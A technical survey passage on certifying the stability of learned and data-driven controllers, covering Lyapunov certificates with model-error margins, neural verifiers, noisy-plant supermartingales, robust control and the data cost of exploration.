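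The derivation of the probability formula holds only when the difference inside the square brackets is positive, but the formula squares that difference, so a negative value can also give a high probability. With the experiment's settings, $M = 20$, $\alpha_2 = 0.01$ and $g = 0.9$, the difference is strongly negative and the formula gives a probability of almost exactly 1. Yet $g = 0.9$ describes a loop that settles slowly, for which short runs should give less confidence.

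The underlying problem would remain even if the constants were repaired. In the stationary distribution, the changes in $L$ average zero, so the quantity that the theorem is meant to prove nonpositive equals $\alpha_3$ times the mean cost. Data can show that the mean cost is small but not that it is exactly zero, because a tiny positive value would produce almost the same measurements.

The cart-and-pole test is still informative. The controller chose among forces of −10, 0 and 10 newtons, and training runs began with the cart within a metre of the centre and the pole nearly upright. Han and colleagues compared their algorithm, L-REINFORCE, with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely when lower costs follow them. In the plotted runs, L-REINFORCE brought both the cart and the pole to their targets from several starting positions. Under REINFORCE, the cart did not settle at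 the centre and the pole kept oscillating. L-REINFORCE can work without its theorem, possibly because once the intermediate values of $L$ drop out of the sum, its training objective is the total cost of a run plus a penalty on the final state, a common objective in predictive control.

Strictly, however, the trained policy can't be mean-square stable. It assigns a probability to each of the three forces using the softmax function, which never gives exactly zero, so even with the pole upright and the cart at rest, the policy sometimes applies 10 newtons and pushes the state away from the target. Always choosing the most probable force would prevent this, but the theorem would then have to be about that deterministic policy.

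Measured trajectories can bound the error that remains at a given step. Suppose a tester records the squared distance from the target, capped at 1, at step 250 of $M$ independent runs and averages the results. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of bounded quantities, adding $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2M)}$ to this average gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the true mean. The added term is 0.27 with 20 runs, which is too coarse for most purposes, and 0.027 with 2,000 runs. This method works for any plant, with or without noise, and needs no Lyapunov function. The bound covers only step 250, and extending it to later steps requires some knowledge of the plant's dynamics.

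## What can be proved once a model has been fitted to data?

A fitted model can supply the knowledge of the plant's dynamics that measured runs alone don't give, but a proof based on the model has to leave room for its error. Control engineers call this route indirect. It has six steps:

1. Collect transitions from the plant.
2. Fit a model $\hat f$ that predicts the next state from the state and action.
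3. Find a bound $\varepsilon(s)$ on the model's error that holds at every state in the region, including states that nobody measured.
4. Train a controller on the model, or take one that already exists.
5. Find a Lyapunov function $L$, often by training a neural network.
6. Verify that $L$ decreases on the model at every state by more than the error could undo.

The controller in step 4 may come from model-free reinforcement learning. Then only the person who checks it needs the model.

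### The margin for model error

Suppose $L$ has Lipschitz constant $\ell$, so that its values at two states differ by at most $\ell$ times the distance between them. The real next state lies within $\varepsilon(s)$ of the predicted one. Hence

$$L\big(f(s,\pi(s))\big) \le L\big(\hat f(s,\pi(s))\big) + \ell\,\varepsilon(s),$$

and $L$ decreases on the real plant wherever

$$L\big(\hat f(s,\pi(s))\big) - L(s) < -\ell\,\varepsilon(s).$$

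Suppose the plant is $x' = 2x + u$, the controller is $u = -1.5x$, and the fitted model is $x' = 1.9x + u$. The model then predicts $0.4x$ where the plant moves to $0.5x$, an error of at most 0.1 for states between $-1$ and 1. The Lyapunov function $L = |x|$ has Lipschitz constant 1, so this error changes $L$ by at most 0.1. On the model, $L$ falls by $0.6|x|$, which exceeds 0.1 only when $|x|$ is greater than 0.167. The proof shows that the state approaches the interval from $-0.167$ to $0.167$ and, once inside, never leaves it. It doesn't show convergence to zero, although the real loop does converge.

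An error bound that shrinks near the equilibrium solves this problem. If the error can be proved to be at most $0.1|x|$, the decrease of $0.6|x|$ exceeds the margin for error everywhere except at zero, so the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. Such a bound requires the model to be exact at the equilibrium.

The choice of $L$ matters too. With $L = x^2$ the Lipschitz constant on this region is 2 and the margin is 0.2, while $L$ falls by $0.84x^2$. The constant error bound then gives a proof only for $|x| > 0.488$, because the single constant reflects the steepest part of $L$, at the edge of the region. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, reduce this waste by using the slope of $L$ at each state. Their condition, in continuous time, is

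$$\nabla L(x)\cdot \hat f(x,\pi(x)) + \|\nabla L(x)\|\,\varepsilon(x) < 0 .$$

They developed the method for plants with known equations and a bounded disturbance, and they say it does not certify an unknown plant. A model error can take the place of the disturbance if someone else has proved a bound on it, and the guarantee is then as strong as that bound.

### Where the error bound comes from

At a measured state, the model's error is visible. Between measurements, a common assumption is that the error changes by at most $K_e$ per unit of distance. If the error at every sample is at most $e$, and every state lies within $r$ of a sample, then

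$$\varepsilon = e + K_e\, r .$$

With $e = 0.005$, $K_e = 4$ and samples 0.02 apart, $r$ is 0.01 and the bound is 0.045. Covering a range from $-1$ to 1 at this spacing takes 100 samples for one variable. For the cart and pole under a fixed controller, it again takes the grid of a hundred million states. If the model must also be accurate for actions that a future controller might choose, it takes a hundred times as many samples.

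No finite data set can confirm $K_e$. The steepest slope between measured points is only a lower limit on the true constant, and using too small a value can invalidate the proof without warning. Suppose the model still predicts a next state of $0.4x$ and the tester trusts the error bound of 0.045. The certificate then implies that the state ends up within 0.075 of zero. But suppose a notch in the cart's track produces an error of 0.18 at $x = 0.3$, midway between samples at 0.29 and 0.31 where the model is accurate. The next state from 0.3 is $0.12 + 0.18 = 0.3$, so the cart stays in the notch forever. The true constant is at least 17.5. A plant whose motion jumps, for instance when a foot hits the ground, has no finite constant.

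Gaussian-process models, which are also used for safe exploration, replace the hard bound with one that holds with a stated probability, provided that their own smoothness assumptions are met.

The controller can also increase the model's error. Wei and colleagues show that if the model is exact at the equilibrium, its error under the controller is at most $(K_x + K_u \gamma_\pi)\|x\|$, where $K_x$ and $K_u$ limit how fast the error changes with the state and the action, and $\gamma_\pi$ is the controller's Lipschitz constant. They allow $\gamma_\pi$ to reach 84 for the cart and pole, so even a $K_u$ of 0.001 would add $0.084\|x\|$ to the bound.

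### When the form of the equations is known

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, avoid the problem of gaps between samples by assuming more about the plant. They write it as

$$\dot x = A\,Z(x,u),$$

where $Z$ is a known list of functions and $A$ is an unknown matrix of coefficients. For a pendulum, the list contains the angle, the angular velocity, the sine of the angle and the torque. If the columns of $X_1$ are measured rates of change and the columns of $Z_0$ are the corresponding values of the list, then $X_1 = AZ_0$. The fit is $A = X_1 Z_0^\dagger$, where $Z_0^\dagger$ is a right inverse of $Z_0$. It exists when the rows of $Z_0$ are linearly independent, which is a form of persistence of excitation.

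If the measurements are exact and the list includes every function in the plant's equations, the fitted equations are the plant's equations, and no margin is necessary. The list may also contain extra functions. A missing function leaves errors that no choice of $A$ removes, though measurement noise can hide them.

If the measured rates contain bounded errors, many matrices fit the data. Hu and colleagues require $L$ to decrease for all of them. Their bound on the errors is a matrix $\Delta$, and their condition (after halving) is

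$$\nabla L\, X_1Z_0^\dagger Z + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|\nabla L\,\Delta\|^2 + \frac{1}{2\alpha}\|Z_0^\dagger Z\|^2 < 0$$

for some positive number $\alpha$. At any one state, the best choice of $\alpha$ makes the last two terms add up to $\|\nabla L\,\Delta\|\,\|Z_0^\dagger Z\|$. This is again the slope of $L$ times the possible model error. Hu and colleagues use the same $\alpha$ at all states and let training choose it, so the margin is larger than necessary at most of them.

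In a pendulum example by Hu and colleagues, each of 50 measurements could be wrong by up to 0.01. They report that certification became harder as they added data, though it still succeeded with 1,000 samples. It became harder because the bound grows with the number of samples and allows all the errors to be in the same direction, whereas random errors would average out.

### Training against counterexamples

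*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) introduced a way to find the controller and the Lyapunov function together for plants with known equations. One neural network represents the controller and another represents $L$. A learner adjusts both to reduce a penalty at sampled states. For the decrease condition, the penalty is zero where $L$ falls by the required amount and otherwise equals the shortfall.

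Once the penalty is zero at all the samples, a verifier searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition. If it finds one, training resumes with that state added to the training set. If it proves that there is none, the pair of networks is certified. The loop may also never end, but that would not show that the plant is hard to stabilise.

Zhou, Quartz, De Sterck and Liu extended the method to unknown dynamics in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022). They trained another network to model the plant from data, bounded its error with a Lipschitz argument, and used the verifier to check that the Lyapunov function decreases even with that error included.

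Verifiers are slow, so newer methods first search for violations with faster techniques. Projected gradient descent starts from random states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that raises the penalty, while keeping it inside the region. Hu and colleagues also use particle swarms, which need no gradients and so still work where the network's output barely changes. These searches can find violations but can't rule them out, so a verifier is still needed to prove that there are none.

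Training from random weights often fails, so Wei and colleagues begin with the linear-quadratic controller for the plant's linearised equations. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) does the same. Like policy iteration, these methods start from a controller that already works near the equilibrium.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli also make part of the verification unnecessary. Their most successful design is

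$$L(x) = \tfrac12\|G(x) - G(0)\|^2,$$

where the network $G$ can neither shrink distances below a factor $\mu$ nor stretch them beyond a factor $\nu$. Whatever its weights, $L$ then lies between $\mu^2\|x\|^2/2$ and $\nu^2\|x\|^2/2$. It is zero only at the equilibrium, and the verifier has to check only the decrease.

### How a verifier covers every state

Satisfiability solvers such as dReal take the negation of the claim, that some state violates the condition, and try to prove it false. dReal checks whole boxes of states at once. In Tedrake's one-variable example, $L = x^2/2$ changes at the rate $-x^2 + x^4$. On the interval from 0.5 to 0.6, $x^2$ lies between 0.25 and 0.36 and $x^4$ between 0.0625 and 0.1296. The rate is therefore at most $-0.25 + 0.1296 = -0.12$, so it is negative for every state in the interval. From 0.2 to 0.9, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit of 0.62. Because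 this limit is positive, it doesn't show whether the condition holds, so the solver splits the interval and tries again.

If dReal proves that no violation exists, the proof is exact, barring software bugs. The counterexamples dReal reports hold only up to a small numerical tolerance, so some are false alarms.

Bound propagation programs such as α,β-CROWN carry linear upper and lower bounds through a neural network layer by layer. A graphics processor can do this for thousands of input boxes in parallel. Branch-and-bound then splits the boxes whose bounds are too loose.

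Wei and colleagues wrote their own branch-and-bound verifier, which also uses the slope and curvature of $L$. If a verifier uses only a Lipschitz constant, the slack in its bounds shrinks in proportion to the width of the box. With the slope at the centre and a bound on the curvature, the slack shrinks with the square of the width. For eight state variables, halving the tolerance multiplies the worst-case number of boxes by 16 instead of 256. Lipschitz networks, whose layers can't stretch distances by more than a fixed factor, supply the curvature bounds. The full benefit applies only to checking that $L$ is positive. The decrease condition involves a controller with sharp corners, so Wei and colleagues use a special bound for it.

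The table gives their results for the smallest version of $L$. The times are for the decrease condition alone. The certified share is the fraction of the examined box of states that no trajectory can leave once inside.

| Plant | State variables | Certified share | dReal | Wei and colleagues' verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 72% | 16 minutes; two of four runs exceeded 1 hour | 0.7 seconds |
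| Unicycle on a circular path | 2 | 62% | 4 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 40% | 2 minutes; three of four runs exceeded 1 hour | 1.3 seconds |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 5.4% | over 4 hours | 13 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | – | over 6 hours | 8.4 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | – | over 12 hours | 9.5 hours |

α,β-CROWN completed the decrease check only for the pendulum and produced numerical errors on the other plants. This probably reflects the form of the condition, since Long and colleagues used the same program to verify a planar quadrotor with equations that advance in discrete steps.

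The certified share for the cart and pole, though small, is larger than the 0.2 per cent of the same box that a linear-quadratic controller reached. A more serious limitation for fitted models is that the certificates allow for only small disturbances. The cart's certificate allows for a friction force of about 0.02 newtons, while the cart's motor can apply 80 newtons. The quadrotor's certificate allows for a sideways acceleration of 0.003 metres per second squared, and a model fitted to measurements from a real quadrotor would have to be extremely accurate to stay within that margin.

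The verifier may also stop and report success when its upper and lower limits agree to within $10^{-6}$, even if the lower limit is slightly below zero. For the quadrotor and the arm, the required rate of decrease is only $10^{-6}\|x\|$, which is smaller than this tolerance at states within a distance of 1 from the origin. A run therefore strictly proves that $L$ decreases at those states if its lower limit reached zero, but not if it stopped because of the tolerance.

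Ledesma Martin and Pauli use mixed-integer optimisation instead. They represent each unit of the network by an on/off variable and compute an upper limit on the change in $L$ over each cell of the region. On a pendulum, their structured network certified an average area of 132 over five runs, compared with 60 for a plain quadratic function. When they extended the region ring by ring without retraining, the averages rose to 821 for the network and 324 for the quadratic function. On a path-following vehicle, the quadratic function did better after the extension, with 56 compared with the network's 24. Complete runs with the structured network took three to four minutes on average. The pendulum was as easy to control as the one in Long and colleagues' formal proofs. The method assumes exact equations, but because $\nu$ also limits the slope of $L$, one could add a margin for model error.

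### The gap around the equilibrium

None of these verifiers can check states arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. In Tedrake's example, interval arithmetic on the range from 0 to $h$ gives an upper bound of $h^4$ on the rate of change of $L$. This bound is positive however small $h$ is, although the true rate is negative. Verifiers therefore leave out a small ball around the equilibrium. Accordingly, Wei and colleagues claim ultimate boundedness, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge that they have not proved asymptotic stability.

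Hu and colleagues use a separate argument to prove convergence inside the ball. They linearise the fitted closed loop and find a quadratic function $x^\top P x$ that decreases along trajectories of the linear part. They then bound the second derivatives of the loop to show that the nonlinear part is too small to reverse this decrease near the equilibrium. If a contour of the quadratic function encloses the ball and lies inside the region where the function decreases, every trajectory that enters the ball converges to the equilibrium.

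Hu and colleagues applied the complete procedure to the Lorenz system, a chaotic plant with three state variables, and to an iron ball held up by a magnet. The magnet's controller could vary the voltage by 2 volts, and the examined region extended 1.5 millimetres either side of a 7-millimetre gap. Both certificates passed, as did the one for the pendulum with noisy data. But they estimate the bound on the second derivatives by taking the largest value at densely sampled points, so this step is not a formal proof. For the magnet, the excluded ball of states has a scaled radius of 0.04 and the argument allows a radius of up to 0.062, so the argument would fail if the true bound were 1.6 times the sampled one. They also sample only inside the excluded ball, although the contour that encloses it reaches further out.

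The controller may have a real fault inside the excluded ball, since learned policies often settle only near the target. *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Quartz, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds a local model to soft actor-critic to correct this. Whenever training brings the state near the equilibrium, the program records transitions, at first with no control action and later with it. Least squares then gives local matrices $\hat A$ and $\hat B$, which determine a linear-quadratic gain. An extra term in the training objective pulls the slope of the policy at the equilibrium towards this gain. After training, subtracting the policy's output at the equilibrium makes the action there exactly zero.

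In simulations, this controller settled on the target while ordinary soft actor-critic only stayed near it. The convergence theorem assumes that soft actor-critic can come arbitrarily close to the optimal policy, which nobody has proved for continuous plants. Quartz and colleagues also used a satisfiability-based tool to verify low-dimensional cases such as the pendulum. That check used the plant's continuous-time equations, which the learner did not have.

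### Noisy plants

With permanent noise, $L$ can't decrease at every step, but its average over the possible next states can. Suppose that $L$ is nonnegative and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(s') \mid s\big] \le L(s) - \kappa$$

at every state outside a target set, for some positive $\kappa$. Until it enters the target set, $L$ is then a supermartingale, the mathematical term for a random quantity that never rises on average. The state reaches the target set with probability 1, in an expected number of steps of at most $L(s_0)/\kappa$. Along the way, the probability that $L$ ever reaches a level $\lambda$ is at most $L(s_0)/\lambda$.

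For the earlier noisy loop $x' = 0.5x + w$ with $L = x^2$, the expected change in $L$ at each step is $1 - 0.75x^2$, which is at most $-2$ when $|x| \ge 2$. From $x = 10$, the state comes within 2 of zero in at most 50 steps on average, and the chance that it reaches 20 first is at most $100/400$, or 25 per cent. Both bounds hold for unlimited time, but they are loose. The state typically comes within 2 of zero in about three steps. This condition applies to each state separately, whereas the data-based theorems average the expected change over visited states, and that average is automatically zero in the long run.

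*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2022) trains a network as $L$ and checks the expected decrease on a grid. Moving from a grid point to a state at distance $\tau$ changes $L(s)$ by at most $\ell\tau$ and the expected next value by at most $\ell\,\ell_f(1+\ell_\pi)\tau$, where $\ell$, $\ell_f$ and $\ell_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of $L$, the plant and the policy. If $L$ is expected to decrease by more than the sum of these amounts at every grid point, then it is expected to decrease everywhere. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) develops certificates of this type for continuous time.

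The proof needs the plant's equations and the distribution of the noise. A fitted model can replace the equations if the margin also includes $\ell\varepsilon$, but errors in the noise distribution matter just as much. If the noise variance in the example were 4, the expected change at $|x| = 2$ would be $+1$, and the certificate would be wrong.

### Proving stability for a set of plants

Robust control starts from a set of plants instead of a single model with an error margin. Write the plant as a known linear part plus an unknown part that receives a signal $v$ and returns a signal $w$. An integral quadratic constraint is an inequality that limits $w$ in terms of $v$. In discrete time it is a sum, for instance

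$$\sum_t \big(\delta^2 v_t^2 - w_t^2\big) \ge 0,$$

which says that the unknown part amplifies signals by a factor of at most $\delta$. If a single quadratic function decreases whenever the inequality holds, every plant in the set is stable.

For the loop $x' = 0.5x + w$ with $v = x$, where $w$ now stands for the unknown part of the plant, it is enough to find a positive multiplier $\lambda$ such that

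$$(0.5x + w)^2 - x^2 + \lambda\big(\delta^2x^2 - w^2\big) < 0$$

for every $x$ and $w$ that are not both zero. With $\lambda = 2$ this works for any $\delta$ below 0.5. In larger problems, a computer searches for the quadratic function and the multipliers by solving a matrix inequality.

The same technique handles a neural controller. The output $w$ of a tanh unit always lies between zero and its input $v$, so $w(v - w) \ge 0$. Replacing each unit with this inequality removes the nonlinear functions from the problem. The proof must then cover every function that satisfies the inequalities, so it may fail even when the network is stable.

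Such a proof also covers a set of controllers, so it can remain valid while the controller is learning. In the one-variable plant with uncertainty $\delta$, $|x|$ shrinks at every step if the gain $-u/x$ stays between $1+\delta$ and $3-\delta$ with some margin, even if the learner changes the gain from one step to the next. With $\delta = 0.4$ the permitted gains run from 1.4 to 2.6, and when $\delta$ reaches 1 none are left.

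Kretchmar, Young, Anderson and colleagues used this idea in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Control with Static and Dynamic Stability* (2001). They placed a neural network in parallel with a conventional robust controller and trained it by reinforcement learning. They calculated a range around the network's current weights within which the loop stays stable even while the weights change. The network learned within this range, and they then calculated a new one. On both of their simulated control tasks, these limits prevented a period of instability that occurred when the network learned without them. Anderson, Young and colleagues extended the method to networks with internal memory in 2007.

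The set must contain the real plant, so an engineer choosing $\delta$ needs a bound on the difference between the plant and the linear model. Finding that bound raises the same difficulty as $K_e$.

### How large a plant each method can handle

| Method | Knowledge of the plant | Largest number of state variables verified |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Coefficients fitted to data, form of the equations known | 3 |
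| Wei and colleagues | Known equations with a bounded disturbance | 8 |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Known equations | 2 |
| Quartz and colleagues | Unknown to the learner, known to the verifier | 2, for the pendulum |
| Lechner and colleagues | Known equations and noise distribution | 2 |
| Integral quadratic constraints | Linear model with a bounded unknown part | Tens are practical |

When Wei and colleagues ran the original method of Chang and colleagues for comparison, training did not converge in a reasonable time for plants with four or more state variables. Verification with Wei and colleagues' own method took 38 times as long for the quadrotor as for the cart and pole, and 68 times as long for the arm as for the quadrotor. The plants differ in more than their number of state variables, but if two more variables multiplied the time by 68 again, verifying a plant with ten would take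 about four weeks, and the Half-Cheetah has 18.

Integral quadratic constraints avoid this growth because the number of unknowns rises only with the square of the number of state variables. A quadratic function of 20 variables, for example, has 210 coefficients. When the method fails on a strongly nonlinear plant, the usual reason is that $\delta$ is too large. A linear model of a running robot is so inaccurate that there may be no controller that satisfies the inequality for the whole set.

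## How does exploration limit what is learned, and can it be made safe?

Learning either a Q-function or a model requires recorded transitions, but a controller that works well produces uninformative ones. It applies only one action in each state, so the data contain no evidence of what any other action would have done.

The plant $x' = 2x + u$ with the gain 1.5 illustrates the problem. Its Q-function has three unknowns, $h_{xx}$, $h_{xu}$ and $h_{uu}$, which multiply the data columns $x^2$, $2xu$ and $u^2$. If the action is always $-1.5x$, the columns are $x^2$, $-3x^2$ and $2.25x^2$. They are proportional, so every transition gives the same equation:

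$$h_{xx} - 3h_{xu} + 2.25h_{uu} = 4.333 .$$

The right side is the cost of following the policy from $x = 1$, and more data add no information. The improved gain, $h_{xu}/h_{uu}$, could therefore be any number. Least-squares software often returns the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which here gives a gain of $-1.33$. That gain multiplies the state by 3.33 at every step. The fit has no error and $h_{uu}$ is positive, so nothing in the fit indicates a problem.

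The same data also fit other plants. Under the gain 1.5, the plant $x' = -x - u$ also halves the state at each step, but its optimal gain is 0.618, while the real plant's is 1.618. On the real plant, a gain of 0.618 makes the state grow by 38 per cent per step. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) uses pairs of larger linear plants that behave identically under one controller. Random disturbances don't distinguish such plants, because they move the state but the action remains proportional to it.

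With $n$ state variables, data from a fixed linear policy determine at most $n(n+1)/2$ combinations of the Q-function's unknowns. For the cart and pole, that is 10 combinations of 15 unknowns. To find all 15, the learner needs persistence of excitation. Let $\varphi_t$ be the vector of products of states and actions at step $t$. The condition requires a window length $N$ and a positive number $\varepsilon$ such that

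$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=s+1}^{s+N}\varphi_t\varphi_t^\top \succeq \varepsilon I \qquad\text{for every } s .$$

In words, every window of $N$ steps carries at least a minimum amount of information about every combination of the unknowns.

The usual remedy is probing noise, a signal $e$ that the learner adds to the action, so that $u = -1.5x + e$. Stronger noise speeds up learning but raises the control cost. If disturbances of standard deviation $\sigma_w$ act on the plant, $N$ steps of probing with standard deviation $\sigma_e$ let the learner estimate the effect of an action with a standard error of about $\sigma_w/(\sigma_e\sqrt N)$. When $\sigma_e$ is a tenth of $\sigma_w$, reducing this error to 0.1 takes 10,000 steps. The noise adds $5.33\,\sigma_e^2$ to the average cost per step, so doubling $\sigma_e$ cuts the number of steps to 2,500 but quadruples the added cost per step.

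### When probing noise biases the estimate

Probing noise causes no bias if the learner fits a Q-function and records the action the plant actually received. The Bellman equation for the Q-function holds for any action, including one with noise added. The noise appears in the Q-value of that action, in the next state and in the cost, and these contributions cancel. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for H2/H∞ Control of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves this cancellation for linear plants with random noise that grows with the state. Its algorithm also learns the worst-case disturbance and adds probing noise to it. This is possible in a simulator, but not on a real plant whose disturbances can't be chosen, such as an aircraft in gusts.

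The cancellation fails if the learner records the intended action instead of the applied one. The two can differ even when the algorithm is correct, because a motor may saturate or deliver its force with an error. Bias also arises if the learner fits a value function $V$, which does not take the action as an input. The learner then attributes the noise's effect on the cost to the policy itself.

This bias is easy to calculate for the small plant. Suppose the learner applies the gain 1.5, adds Gaussian noise to the input, and fits $V = px^2$ by least-squares temporal-difference learning, which chooses $p$ so that the temporal-difference errors are uncorrelated with $x^2$. Over a long undiscounted run the estimate tends to 7, although the true value is 4.333. Weaker noise doesn't reduce the bias, because only the noise keeps the state moving, so the state shrinks with it. A discount factor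 of 0.5 reduces the overestimate from 62 to 26 per cent. This agrees with an earlier result, cited by Asri and Rodrigues, that probing noise distorts policy iteration and discounting lessens the distortion.

Discounting is a poor remedy for this bias because it can also make the optimal controller unstable. It is better to subtract the average cost per step from every measured cost, as Tu and Recht (2018) do in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*. On the small plant, this restores the estimate to 4.333. Zhang and colleagues, who study plants that switch modes at random, cite a Q-learning method by Rizvi and Lin that avoids the bias when sensors do not measure the full state.

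### Gaussian, sinusoidal and decaying noise

Gaussian noise excites all frequencies and needs no design, but its size has no upper limit. A draw lands more than three standard deviations from the mean about once in 370 steps, or every four seconds for a controller that acts 100 times a second. A sum of sinusoids has a known maximum, and an engineer can leave out frequencies at which the machine resonates. The sum must still contain enough frequencies to tell the system's signals apart. Once the initial motion has died away, each frequency contributes two independent signals, a sine and a cosine. The cart and pole has five signals to tell apart, four states and one force, so it needs at least three frequencies.

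Jiang and colleagues found a case in which Gaussian noise fails altogether. Because their plant is random, they restart it many times from the same state and average the results. With fresh noise in each repetition, the average of $2xu$ under the gain 1.5 is still $-3x^2$, exactly proportional to the first column. The noise only adds a constant to the $u^2$ column. A sinusoid has the same value at a given step in every repetition, so averaging does not remove it. The restarts are harder to arrange than suitable noise, since few real machines can return to exactly the same state hundreds of times.

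Engineers often let the probing fade as the controller improves. On a plant without disturbances this does no harm, because a few early transitions determine the unknowns exactly. With disturbances, the rate of decay matters. If the amplitude falls by 10 per cent at each step, even an endless run gives only as much information about the action's effect as 5.3 steps of probing at full strength. If the variance instead falls as $1/\sqrt t$, the information after $T$ steps grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, and so do the total cost of probing and the total cost of the remaining errors in the gain. Tsiamis and colleagues describe $\sqrt T$ as the best known growth rate for regret, the total excess cost over the optimal controller.

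Learners that use neural networks usually make the policy itself random, as soft actor-critic does. Tang and Zhou (2024), in *Regret of Exploratory Policy Improvement and q-Learning*, analyse random policies for plants in continuous time. They note that as the time step shrinks to zero, the Q-function stops depending on the action, because one brief action hardly changes the future. For $x' = 1.01x + 0.01u$, which approximates a controller running at 100 steps a second, a single action moves the state by a hundredth of the action's size, and any disturbance easily hides the effect. Their method therefore learns how fast the Q-function changes with the length of the step. They prove bounds on the error and regret, but only under further assumptions about the function approximation and for plants where the action does not affect the size of the random noise.

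### States that nobody visited

Adding exploration noise to a good controller varies its actions but keeps the state near the target. This is enough to learn how a linear plant behaves everywhere, because its behaviour near the target determines its behaviour elsewhere. Most machines are linear only over a limited range, so data collected near the target may not predict how they behave outside that range.

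Suppose the motor of the small plant can't deliver an action larger than 1 in magnitude. Between $x = -0.5$ and 0.5, the optimal controller never uses an action larger than 0.81, so a record of its runs there is identical to one from an unlimited motor. A critic fitted to this record predicts a cost of $4.236x^2$, or about 17 from $x = 2$. The true cost from there is infinite, because even at full force the next state is $2 \times 2 - 1 = 3$, then 5, then 9. The region of attraction ends at $\pm 1$, which the record doesn't show.

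A sampled certificate has the same gap. The function $L = x^2$ decreases at every recorded state, and a conformal or scenario bound on new runs from the same interval would be correct, but neither result applies to a run that starts at 1.2. A neural critic is less predictable than a quadratic one at unvisited states, because its values there depend on the initial weights and the network's structure as well as on the data.

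Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, conclude that safe learning is impossible in general without further assumptions. A learner must judge whether a state is safe before visiting it, so it has to generalize from the states it has already visited, and the data alone do not justify any particular generalization.

### How much data does a model-free method need?

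For a linear plant, fitting a model takes fewer transitions than fitting a Q-function. The matrices $A$ and $B$ of the cart and pole contain 20 unknown numbers, and each transition gives four equations, one for each component of the next state. Without noise, five sufficiently varied transitions are therefore enough. The Q-function has only 15 unknowns, but each transition gives one equation, so fitting it takes 15 transitions. For Bradtke's flexible beam, fitting the model takes 21 transitions and fitting the Q-function takes 231.

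Tu and Recht prove that a gap remains between model-based and model-free methods when the plant is noisy. They compare two ways of estimating the value function of a fixed stabilising policy from one long run. One fits the closed-loop matrix and calculates the value function from it, and the other uses least-squares temporal-difference learning. Fitting the matrix always gives a smaller expected squared error in the limit of long runs. On one family of plants with state dimension $n$, its error grows no faster than $n^2$, while the temporal-difference error grows at least as fast as $n^3$, for runs of equal length. No method can improve on $n^2$ for this family by more than a constant factor.

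Tu and Recht study REINFORCE for learning a controller, which adjusts the policy directly from the costs of its runs. Such methods usually subtract a predicted cost, called a baseline, from the observed cost, so that the policy update depends only on the difference. The table shows how the learned controller's excess cost scales after $N$ runs of $T$ steps on a plant with $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs.

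| Method | Scaling of the excess cost |
|---|---|
| Fitted model | at most $nm/N$ |
| REINFORCE, in effect without a baseline | at least $T^2mn^3/N$ |
| REINFORCE with the exact value function | at least $Tmn^2/N$ |
| REINFORCE with the exact advantage of each action over the policy's own | at least $m^2n/N$ |

With ten state variables and runs of 100 steps, learning with the value-function baseline takes about a thousand times as many runs as learning with the fitted model, ignoring constant factors. The advantage baseline needs far fewer runs than the value-function baseline, but the analysis assumes it is known exactly, whereas a learner without a model would have to estimate it.

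These results describe very long runs or very large numbers of runs, and the plants in the table are deliberately simple. They are stable without control, the cost ignores the size of the action, and a suitable action can entirely cancel the predictable part of the next state. Tu and Recht do not prove anything about Q-learning in general. The fitted model also has an advantage because a linear model can represent a linear plant exactly. It cannot do this for a running robot, where practitioners commonly expect model-free methods to overtake model-based ones once enough data are available.

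### Linear plants that are exponentially hard to stabilise

Some linear plants are very hard for any method to learn to stabilise, whether or not it uses a model. Tsiamis and colleagues consider a chain of $n$ state variables in which the input acts on the last variable and each variable acts on the one before it. Each link multiplies the signal by a factor $\mu$ below 1. The first variable does not settle by itself, so the controller must influence it through the whole chain. Two such plants differ only in the sign of the final link. A gain that stabilises one pushes the other the wrong way, so the learner must find out the sign. But a probing signal has shrunk to $\mu^{n-1}$ of its original size by the time it reaches that link.

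The relevant measure of a plant is its controllability index $\kappa$, the number of steps that the inputs need to reach every state variable. For a failure probability of at most $\delta$ on every plant of the class, the number of steps $N$ and the average squared input $\sigma_u^2$ must satisfy

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\mu)^2}{2\,\sigma_u^2\,\mu^{2\kappa}}\;\ln\frac{1}{3\delta},$$

where the disturbance has unit variance. With $\mu = 0.5$, inputs of unit size and $\delta = 0.05$, each further link quadruples the requirement. A chain of four needs at least 61 steps, a chain of ten about 250,000, and a chain of twenty about 260 billion, or more than 80 years at 100 steps a second.

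Tsiamis and colleagues also prove that the requirement grows at most exponentially in $\kappa$ if every link has some minimum strength. Size alone therefore does not make a plant hard to learn. For example, a robot arm with a motor at every joint has $\kappa = 2$ however many joints it has, because each motor affects its joint's velocity in one step and its position in the next.

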